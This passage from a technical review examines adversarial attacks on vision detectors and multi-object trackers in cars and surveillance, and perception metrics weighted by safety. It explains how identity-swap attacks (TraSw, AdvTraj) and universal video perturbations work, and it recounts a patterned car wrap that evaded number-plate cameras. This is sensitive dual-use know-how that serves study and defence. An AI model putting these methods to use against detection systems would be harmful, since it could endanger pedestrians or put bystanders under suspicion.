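The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the system discards the suspicious label, it may miss a real obstacle. If the car brakes, the alarm has the same effect as a ghost. In surveillance, an operator can check the image, but only if alarms are rare. At the setting used against *ADC*, a camera taking 30 clean images per second would produce an average of three false alarms per second. Requiring an alarm to persist over several frames would remove brief false alarms, but not the one caused by the boat, which will still be out of place in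 the next frame.

Detectors already do worse on unusual scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked about 36,000 objects in unaltered COCO photographs by how well they fitted their surroundings, and divided them into five equal groups. Five detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the worst-fitting group than in the middle one. Lowering the confidence threshold would not recover all of these objects, because in related tests the detectors often produced no suitable candidate box. A context check that discards unexpected objects would add more misses among the same kinds of objects, giving the detector and the check another shared cause of failure.

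*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that a detector's confidence in ordinary objects varies with the background, while its confidence in a backdoor trigger stays steady. Changing the background can therefore expose the trigger. Because the test looks for steady confidence rather than unusual surroundings, it should not flag a real boat at a stop sign.

### Comparing models instead of expectations

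Another way to avoid penalising unusual scenes is to check whether two models agree. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compared an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object, on 1,000 driving images. Two detections agree if they have the same label and overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5. The check calculates the share of each model's detections that agree with the other's, then combines the two shares into one score. The boat passes this check if both models detect it.

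The best pairs of models reached an AUC of 99.9% against attacks on one of the two. The models in each of these pairs had similar designs, so an attack on one also damaged the other, but it usually caused different errors in each. When Chen and colleagues attacked both models and also rewarded agreement between them, the average score rose to 0.52, compared with 0.91 on clean images and 0.1 or less when the attack targeted one model. The AUC was still 95%, so the check could recognise most attacks, but it couldn't restore the detections lost when the attack reduced the models' mAP to 1.2% and 2.7%.

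These attacks are easy to notice because they disrupted the whole image. If both models find all seven objects at the junction and an attack changes only the stop sign's label in one model's output, six of the seven detections still agree and the score is 0.86, close to the clean average. Chen and colleagues report that their check caught a physical patch aimed at traffic signs, but a score averaged over the scene is better at detecting widespread damage than a single wrong label.

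Vision-language models, which relate images to text, could in principle judge whether a scene makes sense without relying on a fixed table of pairs. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a method that detects manipulated images from the pattern of a model's responses to many general prompts. The method performed well even on kinds of attack it had not been trained on. However, it protects the vision-language model itself, which is a different problem from detecting one false label in a street scene.

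Attackers can also fool such a model. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) presents an attack designed to stop vision-language models from reporting one object while preserving the rest of the scene. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attack built on an openly available vision encoder, the part that processes the image, can be used against any system with the same encoder. If the detector and the model checking it share an encoder, one change to the image might hide a pedestrian from both.

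## Errors that last: tracking in traffic and in surveillance

Most of the attack results so far come from single images, but a camera produces a continuous stream of them. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will often find her in the next, and the tracker can maintain her track in the meantime, so brief errors are fairly harmless. But the tracker also stores information from earlier frames, and an error in that information can persist long after its cause is gone.

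### How a tracker follows many objects

Most trackers rely on a detector to find objects and only link its boxes over time. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*. For each object, the tracker keeps a track, which consists of an identity number and estimates of the box's position, size and speed. For each new frame, a motion model, usually a Kalman filter, predicts where each box should be. The standard version treats each object's speed and direction as constant from one frame to the next. If a pedestrian's box is centred on pixel 400 and has been moving right by 5 pixels per frame, the filter predicts 405.

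The tracker then compares every detected box with every predicted box. It typically scores each pair as one minus their IoU, so a perfect overlap scores zero. It chooses the pairing with the lowest total score and uses each matched detection to correct its track. If the detector finds the pedestrian at 407, the filter places her between 405 and 407 and slightly raises its estimate of her speed.

Overlap is a poor guide when two people cross paths, so some trackers also compare appearance. A separate network turns each person's image into a list of numbers, called re-identification features. One such tracker is FairMOT, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*. Its cost is a weighted sum of the distance in position and the difference in appearance. The stored appearance is a running average:

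a_t = α a_{t−1} + (1 − α) f_t

Here f_t is the person's appearance in the current frame and a_t is the stored version. If α is 0.9 and the tracker matches the wrong person for ten frames, 65% of the stored appearance will come from that wrong person.

The tracker moves a track with no matching detection into a "lost pool". If a later detection fits the track's predicted position, the track resumes with the same number. If none does within a set number of frames, for example 30, the tracker deletes the track, and a person who reappears later gets a new number.

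### When a miss becomes a lost object

Suppose a camera records 30 frames per second and the tracker deletes a track after 30 missed frames. A pedestrian passes behind a van, and the detector misses her for 20 frames, or two-thirds of a second. When she comes out, her track resumes. If the gap had been 40 frames, the tracker would have deleted her track after one second and started a new one when she reappeared. The new track would have no history, so the planner would at first have no estimate of her walking speed.

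The effect of the same rule depends on the frame rate. At 7 frames per second, the rate of one well-known set of surveillance videos, 30 frames last 4.3 seconds, long enough for her to walk 6 metres.

The tracker can also lose her well before the deadline. If she stops walking just as the detections stop, the predicted box keeps moving at 1.4 metres per second. Her own box is perhaps half a metre wide, so after 11 frames the two no longer overlap. If the tracker matches on overlap alone, it will give her a new number when the detector finds her again, even though it would have kept her old track for another 19 frames. Keeping lost tracks for longer doesn't help here, and it gives the tracker more time to match her old track to somebody else.

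Because of a tracker's memory, an attacker gains little by hiding an object briefly, just as a car has to miss a stop sign for some time before it drives past it. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 90% of frames and its failures are independent, the chance that it hides her throughout a given run of 30 frames is only about 4%. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a vanishing attack must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect a tracker, and say that no attack on a detector had managed this.

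Assuming that misses are independent is optimistic, though, because they tend to come in runs. A fault that blinds the whole camera for more than a second would make the tracker delete every track at once. If four pedestrians were in view, the tracker would give them new ID numbers when the camera recovered, and a system that counts people by ID would report eight.

### Lost, hijacked and swapped

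Tracking errors come in a few forms, and their effects differ between a car and a surveillance system.

| Error | What happens | In traffic | In surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track | The tracker deletes the track of an object that is still there | The planner loses the object's measured speed, and perhaps the object | The system counts the person twice |
| Hijacked track | The track leaves its object and follows false boxes | The planner prepares for a path the object isn't taking | The operator watches the wrong spot |
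| Swapped identities | Two tracks exchange their objects | Each object inherits the other's past movement | The system follows the wrong person |

Published success rates often don't separate these errors. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier papers on hijacking and swapping counted an attack as successful if the target received a different number, whatever happened to the old one.

Hijacking came first, in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia and colleagues, 2020), which used a patch to erase a vehicle's true box and create a false one slightly to the side. After a few frames the track has a false speed, so it keeps drifting after the attack stops and no longer matches the real vehicle. The demonstration was digital and had only one tracked object in the scene. Later researchers questioned whether a physical patch could remove one box and create another at once. Lin and colleagues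 also found that hijacking did much worse than their own attack against ByteTrack, a newer tracker, when both were tested on it, especially in crowds.

### Four frames that change the rest of the video

Lin and colleagues' attack, TraSw, exploits the moment when two pedestrians overlap in the image. Faint changes to a few frames make each person's features resemble the other's stored appearance, and shift each detected box towards the other's predicted position. The tracker then swaps their identities. The swap can last until the end of the video, even though the later frames are unaltered, because each track now stores the other person's position, speed and appearance.

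Lin and colleagues tested the attack on FairMOT and ByteTrack with three standard sets of pedestrian videos, and report a success rate of over 95%. The attack needed about four altered frames on average, or 0.13 seconds at 30 frames per second. Attacks that only hid people from the detector struggled to reach 90% even when they altered 20 frames, because the tracker's memory is longer than that.

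Crowds may help this attacker, because the attack needs someone to cross the target's path, and that is more likely when more people are around. But the attacker also has to know the model and alter the video before it reaches the tracker, which is hard to do outside a laboratory.

### An attack that consists of walking

AdvTraj, an attack by Wang and colleagues, works without altering the image. The tracker can give two people the wrong identities even when the detector draws a perfect box around every person in every frame.

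The weakness lies in the matching, which minimises the total cost for everyone in view. Suppose that Ann changes speed abruptly while she is close to Ben, so her predicted box is in the wrong place. The costs might then look like this:

| | Ann's track | Ben's track |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of Ann | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Detection of Ben | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The correct pairing totals 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the swapped one totals 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the tracker chooses the lower total and swaps them. Ben's detection fits his own track better than it fits Ann's, but he still loses his identity because of how Ann moved. The failure comes from matching the two people jointly. The detections contain no error, so neither recall nor mAP would reflect it.

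Wang and colleagues first tested this in a driving simulator. A program computed, step by step, a path that a person could physically walk, intended to pass the attacker's number to a particular bystander. They optimised the path against SORT, a simple tracker, then tried it on five others. In separate tests, people performed simplified movements in front of a real camera without knowing which tracker would process the recording. The table gives the results for a surveillance camera mounted high above pedestrians. In each pair, the first figure is the success rate in per cent, and the second is how often the same error occurred without an attack.

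| Tracker | Compares appearance | Simulated attacker | Person, similar clothes | Person, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100 / 0 | 30 / 8 | 32.5 / 6 |
| ByteTrack | No | 89 / 0 | 40 / 12 | 30 / 8 |
| OC-SORT | No | 92 / 0 | 27.5 / 6 | 32.5 / 6 |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 93 / 0 | 45 / 14 | 22.5 / 10 |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 74 / 0 | 6.5 / 4 | 5 / 2 |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 84 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

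People fooled the trackers far less often than the simulated attacker did, even though they were held to a lower standard. The simulated attacker had to achieve a lasting exchange of numbers, while for people a transfer in either direction counted. Each human figure rests on only a few dozen attempts, so differences of ten points between trackers may be chance. StrongSORT's zeros are probably real, but they show resistance only to clumsy attackers, because the computed paths fooled it 84% of the time when both walkers looked alike.

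This attack mostly increases the rate of an error that trackers already make without it. When two people's paths crossed at random in front of the real camera, with no attack, several trackers confused them in roughly one case in ten. DeepSORT, a popular tracker that relies mainly on appearance, confused them in 22.5% to 40% of cases without the attack and in 50% to 75% with it.

AdvTraj also worked from a car's point of view. In simulation, with pedestrians crossing in front of a stopped car, it succeeded on the five other trackers 45% to 78% of the time, compared with at most 16% without an attack. With pedestrians on the pavement beside a moving car, the range was 66% to 85%. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a pedestrian who is heading for the car's path but inherits the track of somebody walking alongside it, so the planner ignores the person about to step out. They measured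 how often identities were swapped, but not how a car would respond.

In traffic, an identity error may fade fairly quickly. The planner uses identity mainly to work out speed and direction, and the tracking filter re-estimates these from the next detections, perhaps within a second. That delay can still matter if a pedestrian is close. In surveillance, the identity is the result, and later frames will not correct it.

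### One pattern for the whole video

An attack on many objects has to make them all fail with one image. An attack on video can go further and use one change for every object in every frame. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) look for a pattern δ that solves

min over δ of −(1/B) Σ_b L(f(x_b + δ), f(x_b)) + λ₁‖δ‖_* + (λ₂/2)‖δ‖²_F

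where x_b is frame b of a clip with B frames, f is the detector, and L is large when the detections disappear. (The formula is for one colour channel. The full version adds up the penalties for all of them.) The last term keeps the pattern faint. The middle term, the nuclear norm, penalises complicated patterns. It favours patterns that a few row profiles multiplied by a few column profiles can reproduce, and these mostly settle into the background. An ordinary penalty on the number of changed pixels tends to produce noise that flickers and trails behind moving people, which is easier to notice.

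Jacob and colleagues tested the attack on Mask R-CNN with three sets of videos, with average clip lengths between 83 and 120 seconds. They report that it suppressed the boxes consistently, and more effectively than two earlier attacks of the same family. The attacker needs the detector's parameters and enough footage to optimise the pattern. A fixed surveillance camera is probably a convenient target because its background hardly changes.

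Such an attack matters for a tracker because the misses have the same cause in every frame, leaving the tracker few frames in which to recover. The main score, the number of boxes in the attacked clip divided by the number in the clean one, doesn't capture this. A ratio of 0.1 could mean that every tenth frame is intact, in which case a tracker with a 30-frame memory could keep most of its tracks. It could also mean that the detector finds the same one person in ten in every frame and always misses the other nine. The score also counts false boxes, so five of them would offset five missed people.

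### What surveillance errors do to people

Surveillance systems rarely control a vehicle, so their errors cause harm in different ways. The simplest error is failing to detect a person. Jacob and Shao, who work at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, give the example of cameras that watch for workers near dangerous machines. If the detector misses a worker, the machine may keep running.

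Wrong counts can be just as serious. Suppose 50 people were in a building when the fire alarm went off, and a camera at the exit counts them as they leave. If 49 come out, but the tracker briefly loses one of them and gives her a new number, it counts her twice and the total is 50. The fire brigade then has no reason to look for the person still inside.

Many surveillance cameras also work alone, without the radar or lidar that might reveal a camera's mistake in a car. People could in principle catch these mistakes, but they usually look later, and only at what the software has flagged. When a system processes more video than anyone could watch, human review therefore offers little protection against a miss, because nobody knows that the unflagged footage contains anything.

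Wrong identities can send the police after the wrong person, even without an attacker. Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a journalist who was driving a Range Rover from the manufacturer's press fleet. The fleet's number plates all have the characters 34 and DTM, separated by a small number that differs from car to car. When a plate was reported stolen, the record left out the small number. The cameras' software ignored it too, so the Range Rover matched and the cameras began to alert the local police. Because of the same incomplete record, four other cars with similar plates were being tracked around Minnesota that week. The Drive, the journalist's own outlet, reports that he and his wife were unharmed, but Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, mentions innocent drivers whom police stopped at gunpoint after incorrect plate matches.

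### A wrapped car and a number-plate camera

The cameras in the Range Rover case belong to a network built by Flock Safety, which dominates the American market for automated number-plate readers. *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (Whittaker, 2026) puts the network at 135,000 cameras or more, and police officers can search cameras far outside their own area. Officers can also search without a full plate. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) cites a 2024 company presentation about a "Vehicle Fingerprint", which lets officers search for a car by its stickers, decals and roof rack.

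In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen tested an adversarial pattern against one of these cameras at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern with help from Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, and left the number plate visible. According to Swearingen, the camera recorded the car but its software did not register a vehicle. "We proved it was effective," he said in an interview that TechSpot and Cluley retell, though he conceded that the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops noted in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* that this was a single test and that the video was not yet out.

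Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the software was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen says that the camera saves a photograph only if this figure is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car after the team covered the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too, which makes the car hard to drive.

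Swearingen developed the pattern by having a model generate designs, test them on detection software and improve the ones that failed, about 31 million times in all. He told his interviewer that the results defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. In *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company, 2026), he says he is still looking for a pattern that beats many models at once, though he calls beating a single one "a solved problem". He keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera makers can't train against them, which makes his claim about the 11 detectors hard for outsiders to check.

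Even a wrap that worked most of the time might not keep a driver from being recorded, because every camera is another chance to detect the car. If the wrap had an 80% chance of working at each camera, independently, the driver would pass ten cameras undetected only 11% of the time. Cameras with the same software probably don't fail independently, so a good pattern might defeat nearly all of them, but a software update might suddenly make it useless. And if one camera does register the car, the garish pattern makes the Yaris very easy to find again.

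Face recognition has a similar gap between demonstrations and real-world use. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

### Evasion as a failure and as a defence

For the police, a car that the software can't register is a security failure. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that police leaders credit the cameras with helping to find stolen vehicles and missing people, and that a preliminary study suggests the cameras deter car theft. A pattern that hides a commuter's car from the cameras could also hide a car used in a burglary or an abduction, and if the pattern is on sale to everyone, the seller can't choose who uses it.

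Swearingen, by contrast, says that privacy is a fundamental right, that he felt uneasy about cameras tracking him at a protest, and that the patterns let people "opt out of being tracked". Evidence suggests his worry is reasonable. Zeff (2026), in *Missouri and Kansas police use cameras to track license plates*, reports that police in Lenexa, Kansas, used plate readers to track a resident who had written a column criticising them. The digital-rights group EFF cites an investigation that found a Texas sheriff's office had searched data from more than 83,000 cameras for a woman it suspected of managing her own abortion. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told Michigan Public that police can now look up where any driver was at any time, including trips to the doctor or daycare.

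The two sides disagree about whether such monitoring should exist at all, and testing a detector can't settle that. Legislators have begun to address the question directly. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes responses that include statehouse bans. Wrapping a car is a poor substitute for such rules because it protects only people with the money and patience to do it and leaves everyone else in the database.

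The dispute affects what a robustness score means. A pedestrian wants the approaching car to detect her, so higher recall under attack makes her safer. The same is true of a missing child or a worker beside a machine. But higher recall leaves the columnist in Lenexa more exposed, and an evaluation that counts every evasion as a failure in effect favors the operator. It would be more honest for an evaluation to state whom detection is supposed to protect, and from what.

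Identity swaps are easier to judge than evasion. Someone who hides from a camera may frustrate a legitimate search, but someone who passes their identity to a bystander, as in AdvTraj, puts an uninvolved person under suspicion. Privacy advocates have as much reason as police to object to that. A single error rate that combines misses and swaps doesn't show how many of the errors are swaps, the kind both groups could agree is harmful.

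A person wearing an evasive pattern may also need surveillance cameras to miss them and cars to detect them. Swearingen's project sells hoodies and T-shirts designed to stop software from recognising a person. Surveillance cameras and driver-assistance systems can rely on similar detectors, so a hoodie that hides its wearer from the camera above a crossing might also hide them from an approaching car.

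## Which missed objects matter

Suppose a detector misses both a parked car 80 metres away and a child standing in the lane. Only missing the child is likely to kill anyone, but mAP may fall by the same amount for each miss. mAP does not account for criticality, which is how much an error about an object, or a set of objects, endangers people.

The reason is that every missed object adds zero to average precision, whatever its distance, speed or direction. If a test set contains 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians and the detector is otherwise perfect, missing any one of them lowers the average precision of its class by a thousandth. If there were only 100 pedestrians, missing one would lower it by a hundredth, ten times the drop from missing a car, but a pedestrian behind a fence would still count as much as the child.

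The same problem applies to false boxes. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out that a detector that always puts a false box directly in front of the car gets roughly the same mAP as one that always puts it 30 metres behind.

Researchers have tried to fix this by weighting each object, by setting geometric conditions that a safe bounding box must meet, and by comparing the plans a car would make with and without the errors.

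### Weights for each object

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) uses a model that gives each object three scores between 0 and 1, for its distance, whether its path leads to a collision, and how soon the collision would happen. An object's criticality is a weighted sum of these scores, and safety-weighted recall is the detected objects' share of the total criticality. If a scene contains only a child with a criticality of 0.9 and a parked car with a criticality of 0.1, a detector that misses only the child has a safety-weighted recall of 10%, and one that misses only the car has 90%. Ordinary recall is 50% in both cases.

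An older metric, from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020), also estimates what a collision would do to people. It predicts where every object will be during the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than a set safety distance in that time. The metric then estimates the impact speed and multiplies the frame's score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, 0.5 if it risks serious ones and 0 if somebody would probably die. Only the worst missed object in the frame determines this factor.

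Volk and colleagues illustrate the metric with a street scene from KITTI. The detector found five of the nine objects and made no false detections, so its recall was 56% and its precision 100%. Two of the four missed objects were critical, one of them a cyclist. A collision with the cyclist would probably have been fatal, so the safety score was 0. Because the researchers had increased the recorded speeds to produce a collision, the example doesn't show how dangerous the real situation was.

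The metric can also change which detector looks better. On the KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

Members of the same group published a successor in December 2025. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, argue that some parts of the older metric measure nearly the same thing, and that its rule for deciding which objects are relevant works poorly in some dangerous situations. The new metric scores the detection of objects and lanes together. For objects, it multiplies criticality, c, by the likely severity of a collision to get a weight, w. Severity comes from accident statistics and depends, for a pedestrian, on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. The object score is

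S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where the worst miss comes first and so counts 16 times, and the second worst counts four times. Detected objects presumably add nothing to the numerator, since otherwise the score would not depend on the detector. (The paper describes sorting the weights in increasing order, but its aim of emphasising the worst case requires the opposite.)

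Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 159 accident scenarios, using statistical models instead of real detectors. In one scenario, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection and the detector misses a car coming from the left. As the two cars drew closer over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

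### How hard would the car have to brake?

A weight of 0.9 has no physical meaning, which makes it hard to say what would be acceptable. In March 2026, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, proposed to measure each error by the effort of avoiding a collision. For a missed object that keeps a constant speed, the braking the car needs is

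a = (v_ego − v_obj)² / (2[R − (v_ego − v_obj)t])

where R is the distance to the object, v_ego and v_obj are the two speeds, and t is the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the child is standing 20 metres ahead, it has to brake at 2.9 m/s². If she is 10 metres ahead, the figure is 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value during the whole time that the detector misses the object. The full version also allows for objects that speed up or slow down.

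The other two measures are false speed reduction (FSR) and lateral evasion acceleration (LEA). FSR is the total speed the car would lose by braking for a ghost, so a ghost that lasts longer scores higher. LEA is how sharply the car would have to move sideways to avoid the object, real or false.

Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to three perception systems and two datasets of real driving, and found that 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. The measures also ranked some systems in the opposite order from a simple count. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT reported fewer ghost cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its ghosts were more persistent and would have made the car lose about 50% more speed in total.

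The high scores are less trustworthy than the low ones. A filter first selects the objects that could collide with the car, but it does not account for lanes. Roughly 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes with a critical MDR were not in the ego vehicle's path, and many of these were probably in oncoming lanes or farther away. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the measures for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying that a system is safe.

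### Boxes that err on the safe side

Geometric measures concern objects that the detector has found but placed badly. Suppose the rear of a 10-metre-long truck is 20 metres ahead of the car. One detector places the box 2 metres too far away, and another places it 2 metres too close. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.67 with the truck, but only the first could make the car brake too late.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each box on two conditions. The box should cover the whole object as seen from the car, and its near side, seen from above, should be no farther away than the object's. The second truck box meets the distance condition and the first doesn't. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule, which rejects a box if its nearest surface is more than half a metre too far away. When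 the researchers rotated otherwise correct boxes by increasing angles, mAP stayed at 100, while their own measure fell along with a simulated car's driving score.

Liao and colleagues combine their conditions with the standard nuScenes detection score (NDS), which gives half its weight to mAP and half to the accuracy of position, size, orientation and speed. In their earlier driving simulations, the combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS alone and 0.699 for mAP.

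They also trained detectors with a related measure, a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the car. Adding it to the training of SparseDrive, a model that goes from camera images to a planned path, reduced the collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, but also lowered NDS from 52.4% to 51.5%. The same measure revealed a weakness in detectors that combine a car's lidar with one beside the road. The roadside lidar raised ordinary mAP from the car's viewpoint by 10.5 points but the safety-oriented version by only 0.7, because the combined detector tended to place objects slightly too far away.

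These conditions are of little use for judging which missed objects matter, because they check the detector's boxes and a missed object has none. Liao and colleagues measure misses only in the NDS half of their score, which counts a missed child the same as a missed parked car. Tanaka and colleagues also leave out objects hidden from the self-driving car, arguing that they rarely affect its plan. That is reasonable for a car parked behind a building, but not for a child about to step out from behind a van.

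### Comparing the plans

Philion and colleagues took a different approach with planning KL divergence (PKL), which compares what a planner would do with the detector's list of objects and with the correct one. The formula is

PKL(A) = Σ_Δ D_KL( p_θ(x_{t+Δ} | o\*) ‖ p_θ(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) )

Here A(s) is the list of objects that the detector A reports from s, the sensor data up to time t, and o\* is the correct list. The position of the ego vehicle Δ seconds later is x_{t+Δ}. The planner, p_θ, is a neural network with parameters θ. It divides the surroundings into 30-centimetre squares and gives each square a probability of containing the car at time t+Δ. Philion and colleagues trained it on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories, so its plans imitate how people drive.

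D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all the squares. The outer sum adds these divergences for each quarter-second over about four seconds. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

In a simplified example, the grid has only two outcomes, in which the car either stops or drives on. With the correct list, the planner stops with a probability of 0.9. If the child is missing from the list, the probability falls to 0.2, and the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the parked car is missing instead, the probability might fall only to 0.88, for a divergence of about 0.002. The metric therefore penalizes missing the child far more heavily, even though no one has labeled children in the lane as important.

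The planner receives each list of objects as a whole, so the PKL for two errors together can be higher or lower than the sum of their separate scores. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) provide evidence of this for ghosts in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*. They placed a circle of false cars 10 metres from the ego vehicle. Doubling the number of cars from five to ten nearly tripled PKL, from 59 to 162, but PKL was 196 with 20 cars and 195 with 30. Guo and colleagues suggest that the planner tries to find a path through moderate traffic but stops planning to move forward when the traffic is extreme.

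Guo and colleagues also scored all the detectors submitted to a nuScenes competition. PKL and mAP ranked the detectors similarly overall (rank correlation 0.93), but much less so among those with an mAP above 0.45 (0.47). In more crowded scenes, mAP improved but PKL worsened. One lidar detector's mAP rose from 0.48 in scenes with up to ten objects to 0.67 in scenes with 60 to 70, while its PKL rose from 0.12 to 1.26.

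### Whose planner?

One objection to PKL is that its scores depend on the planner. A detector might score well only because the planner makes poor use of the information the detector gets wrong. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) also evaluate perception through a planner. They accept this dependence and say that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner.

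In Li and Yang's example, how much a missed obstacle matters depends on how hard the planner makes the car brake. A car drives at 14 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle that the detector misses. If the car brakes gently, for comfort, it needs about 30 metres to stop. By their measure, a miss is then worst when the obstacle is 30 metres ahead, because the car could only just have avoided it. At 20 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even if the detector had seen it. A car that brakes harder stops in about 20 metres, so a miss at 20 metres matters much more for that car.

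This ranking seems to treat all collisions as equally bad. Even the gently braking car would have hit the obstacle at roughly 9 metres per second instead of 14 if it had detected it at 20 metres. If the obstacle were a person, the lower speed could save their life.

Li and Yang also object that a change of plan isn't the same as harm. A ghost may send the car on a long but harmless detour, while a small sideways movement may make it hit something. Their measure therefore uses the costs the planner assigns to actions. It takes the best action given the correct list, calculates how much lower its cost is than each alternative's, and records how far the errors reduce that difference in the worst case. Ten drivers compared pairs of scenarios that this measure and PKL ranked differently, and agreed with Li and Yang's measure 61% of the time. In the original PKL study, people preferred PKL to NDS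 79% of the time, though some of their comments suggest that they didn't fully understand the task.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi also found that a score based on plans can fail to reflect a gain in safety. They kept every detected box with a high criticality, even if the detector had little confidence in it. One detector's mean PKL worsened slightly, from 79.0 to 81.4, because many of these boxes were false. But in one scene the change restored a bus that the usual threshold had removed, and the planner chose a safer path.

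The best evidence against relying on planner-based measures comes from simulated driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same driving system and counted collisions. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.77 for a planner-based measure, the average distance between plans made from detected objects and plans made from the correct ones. Average precision with more weight on nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955.

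That is a good argument for using simple weights to compare ordinary detectors, but Schreier and colleagues used a single planner and did not test PKL itself. They also averaged over many routes with natural errors, so their result doesn't show which measure would identify a rare scene in which several errors combine.

### Danger does not add up

In a constructed example of such a scene, five pedestrians cross the road together, and the car stops if it detects any one of them. As with the two pedestrians in the earlier example of equal recall, the car is dangerous only if it misses all of them. The table applies three of the object-by-object measures to this scene, with criticality and severity both set to 1 because all five pedestrians are equally critical and the car is moving fast enough to kill.

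| Pedestrians missed | Recall, weighted or not | Factor of Volk and colleagues | Object score of Gamerdinger and colleagues | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 1 | Stops |
| One | 80% | 0 | 0.30 | Stops |
| Four | 20% | 0 | 0.04 | Stops |
| All five | 0% | 0 | 0 | Hits them |

None of the three measures changes much when misses become fatal. The first miss, which is harmless here, removes 70% of the December 2025 score, while the fifth, which is fatal, removes only 4%. MDR doesn't help either, because the braking needed for each missed pedestrian is the same whether or not the car has detected the others.

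PKL could capture this case. With a sensible planner, it would stay close to 0 until the fifth pedestrian disappeared from the list and then jump. But it would give almost no warning at four misses, when the car's decision to stop depends on a single detection. If that one pedestrian reaches the pavement first, the car may set off towards the other four. Li and Yang's measure could register the earlier misses, provided that the planner's cost of driving on grows with the number of people in the way.

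In surveillance, how much a missed person matters depends on the task. If five intruders enter, an alarm that sounds for any person fails only if the detector misses all five, whereas a headcount is too low by one for each person missed.

In a second constructed example, a miss that would be harmless by itself becomes dangerous because of another error. A car travelling at 20 metres per second detects an obstacle, as wide as a car, only when it is 28 metres away. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car would need to brake at 9.1 m/s² to stop in time, but it can manage only 8. Steering into the next lane would require a sideways acceleration of 3.8 m/s², which is uncomfortable but possible. The planner therefore swerves into that lane, where the detector has missed another car driving alongside.

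If the detector had found the obstacle in time, the ego vehicle would have braked in its own lane, and missing the neighbour would not have mattered. If it had found the neighbour, the ego vehicle could have braked as hard as possible and hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. With both errors, the ego vehicle steers into its neighbour at nearly full speed.

The effort-based measures give the neighbour a score of zero because it is travelling at the same speed, so no braking is needed, and it is already far enough to the side. Kaul and colleagues describe a real recording in which avoiding a missed car ahead required either the maximum braking of 10 m/s² or a gentle lane change of 0.5 m/s². That lane change is safe only if the next lane is empty, which LEA does not take into account because it scores one object at a time.

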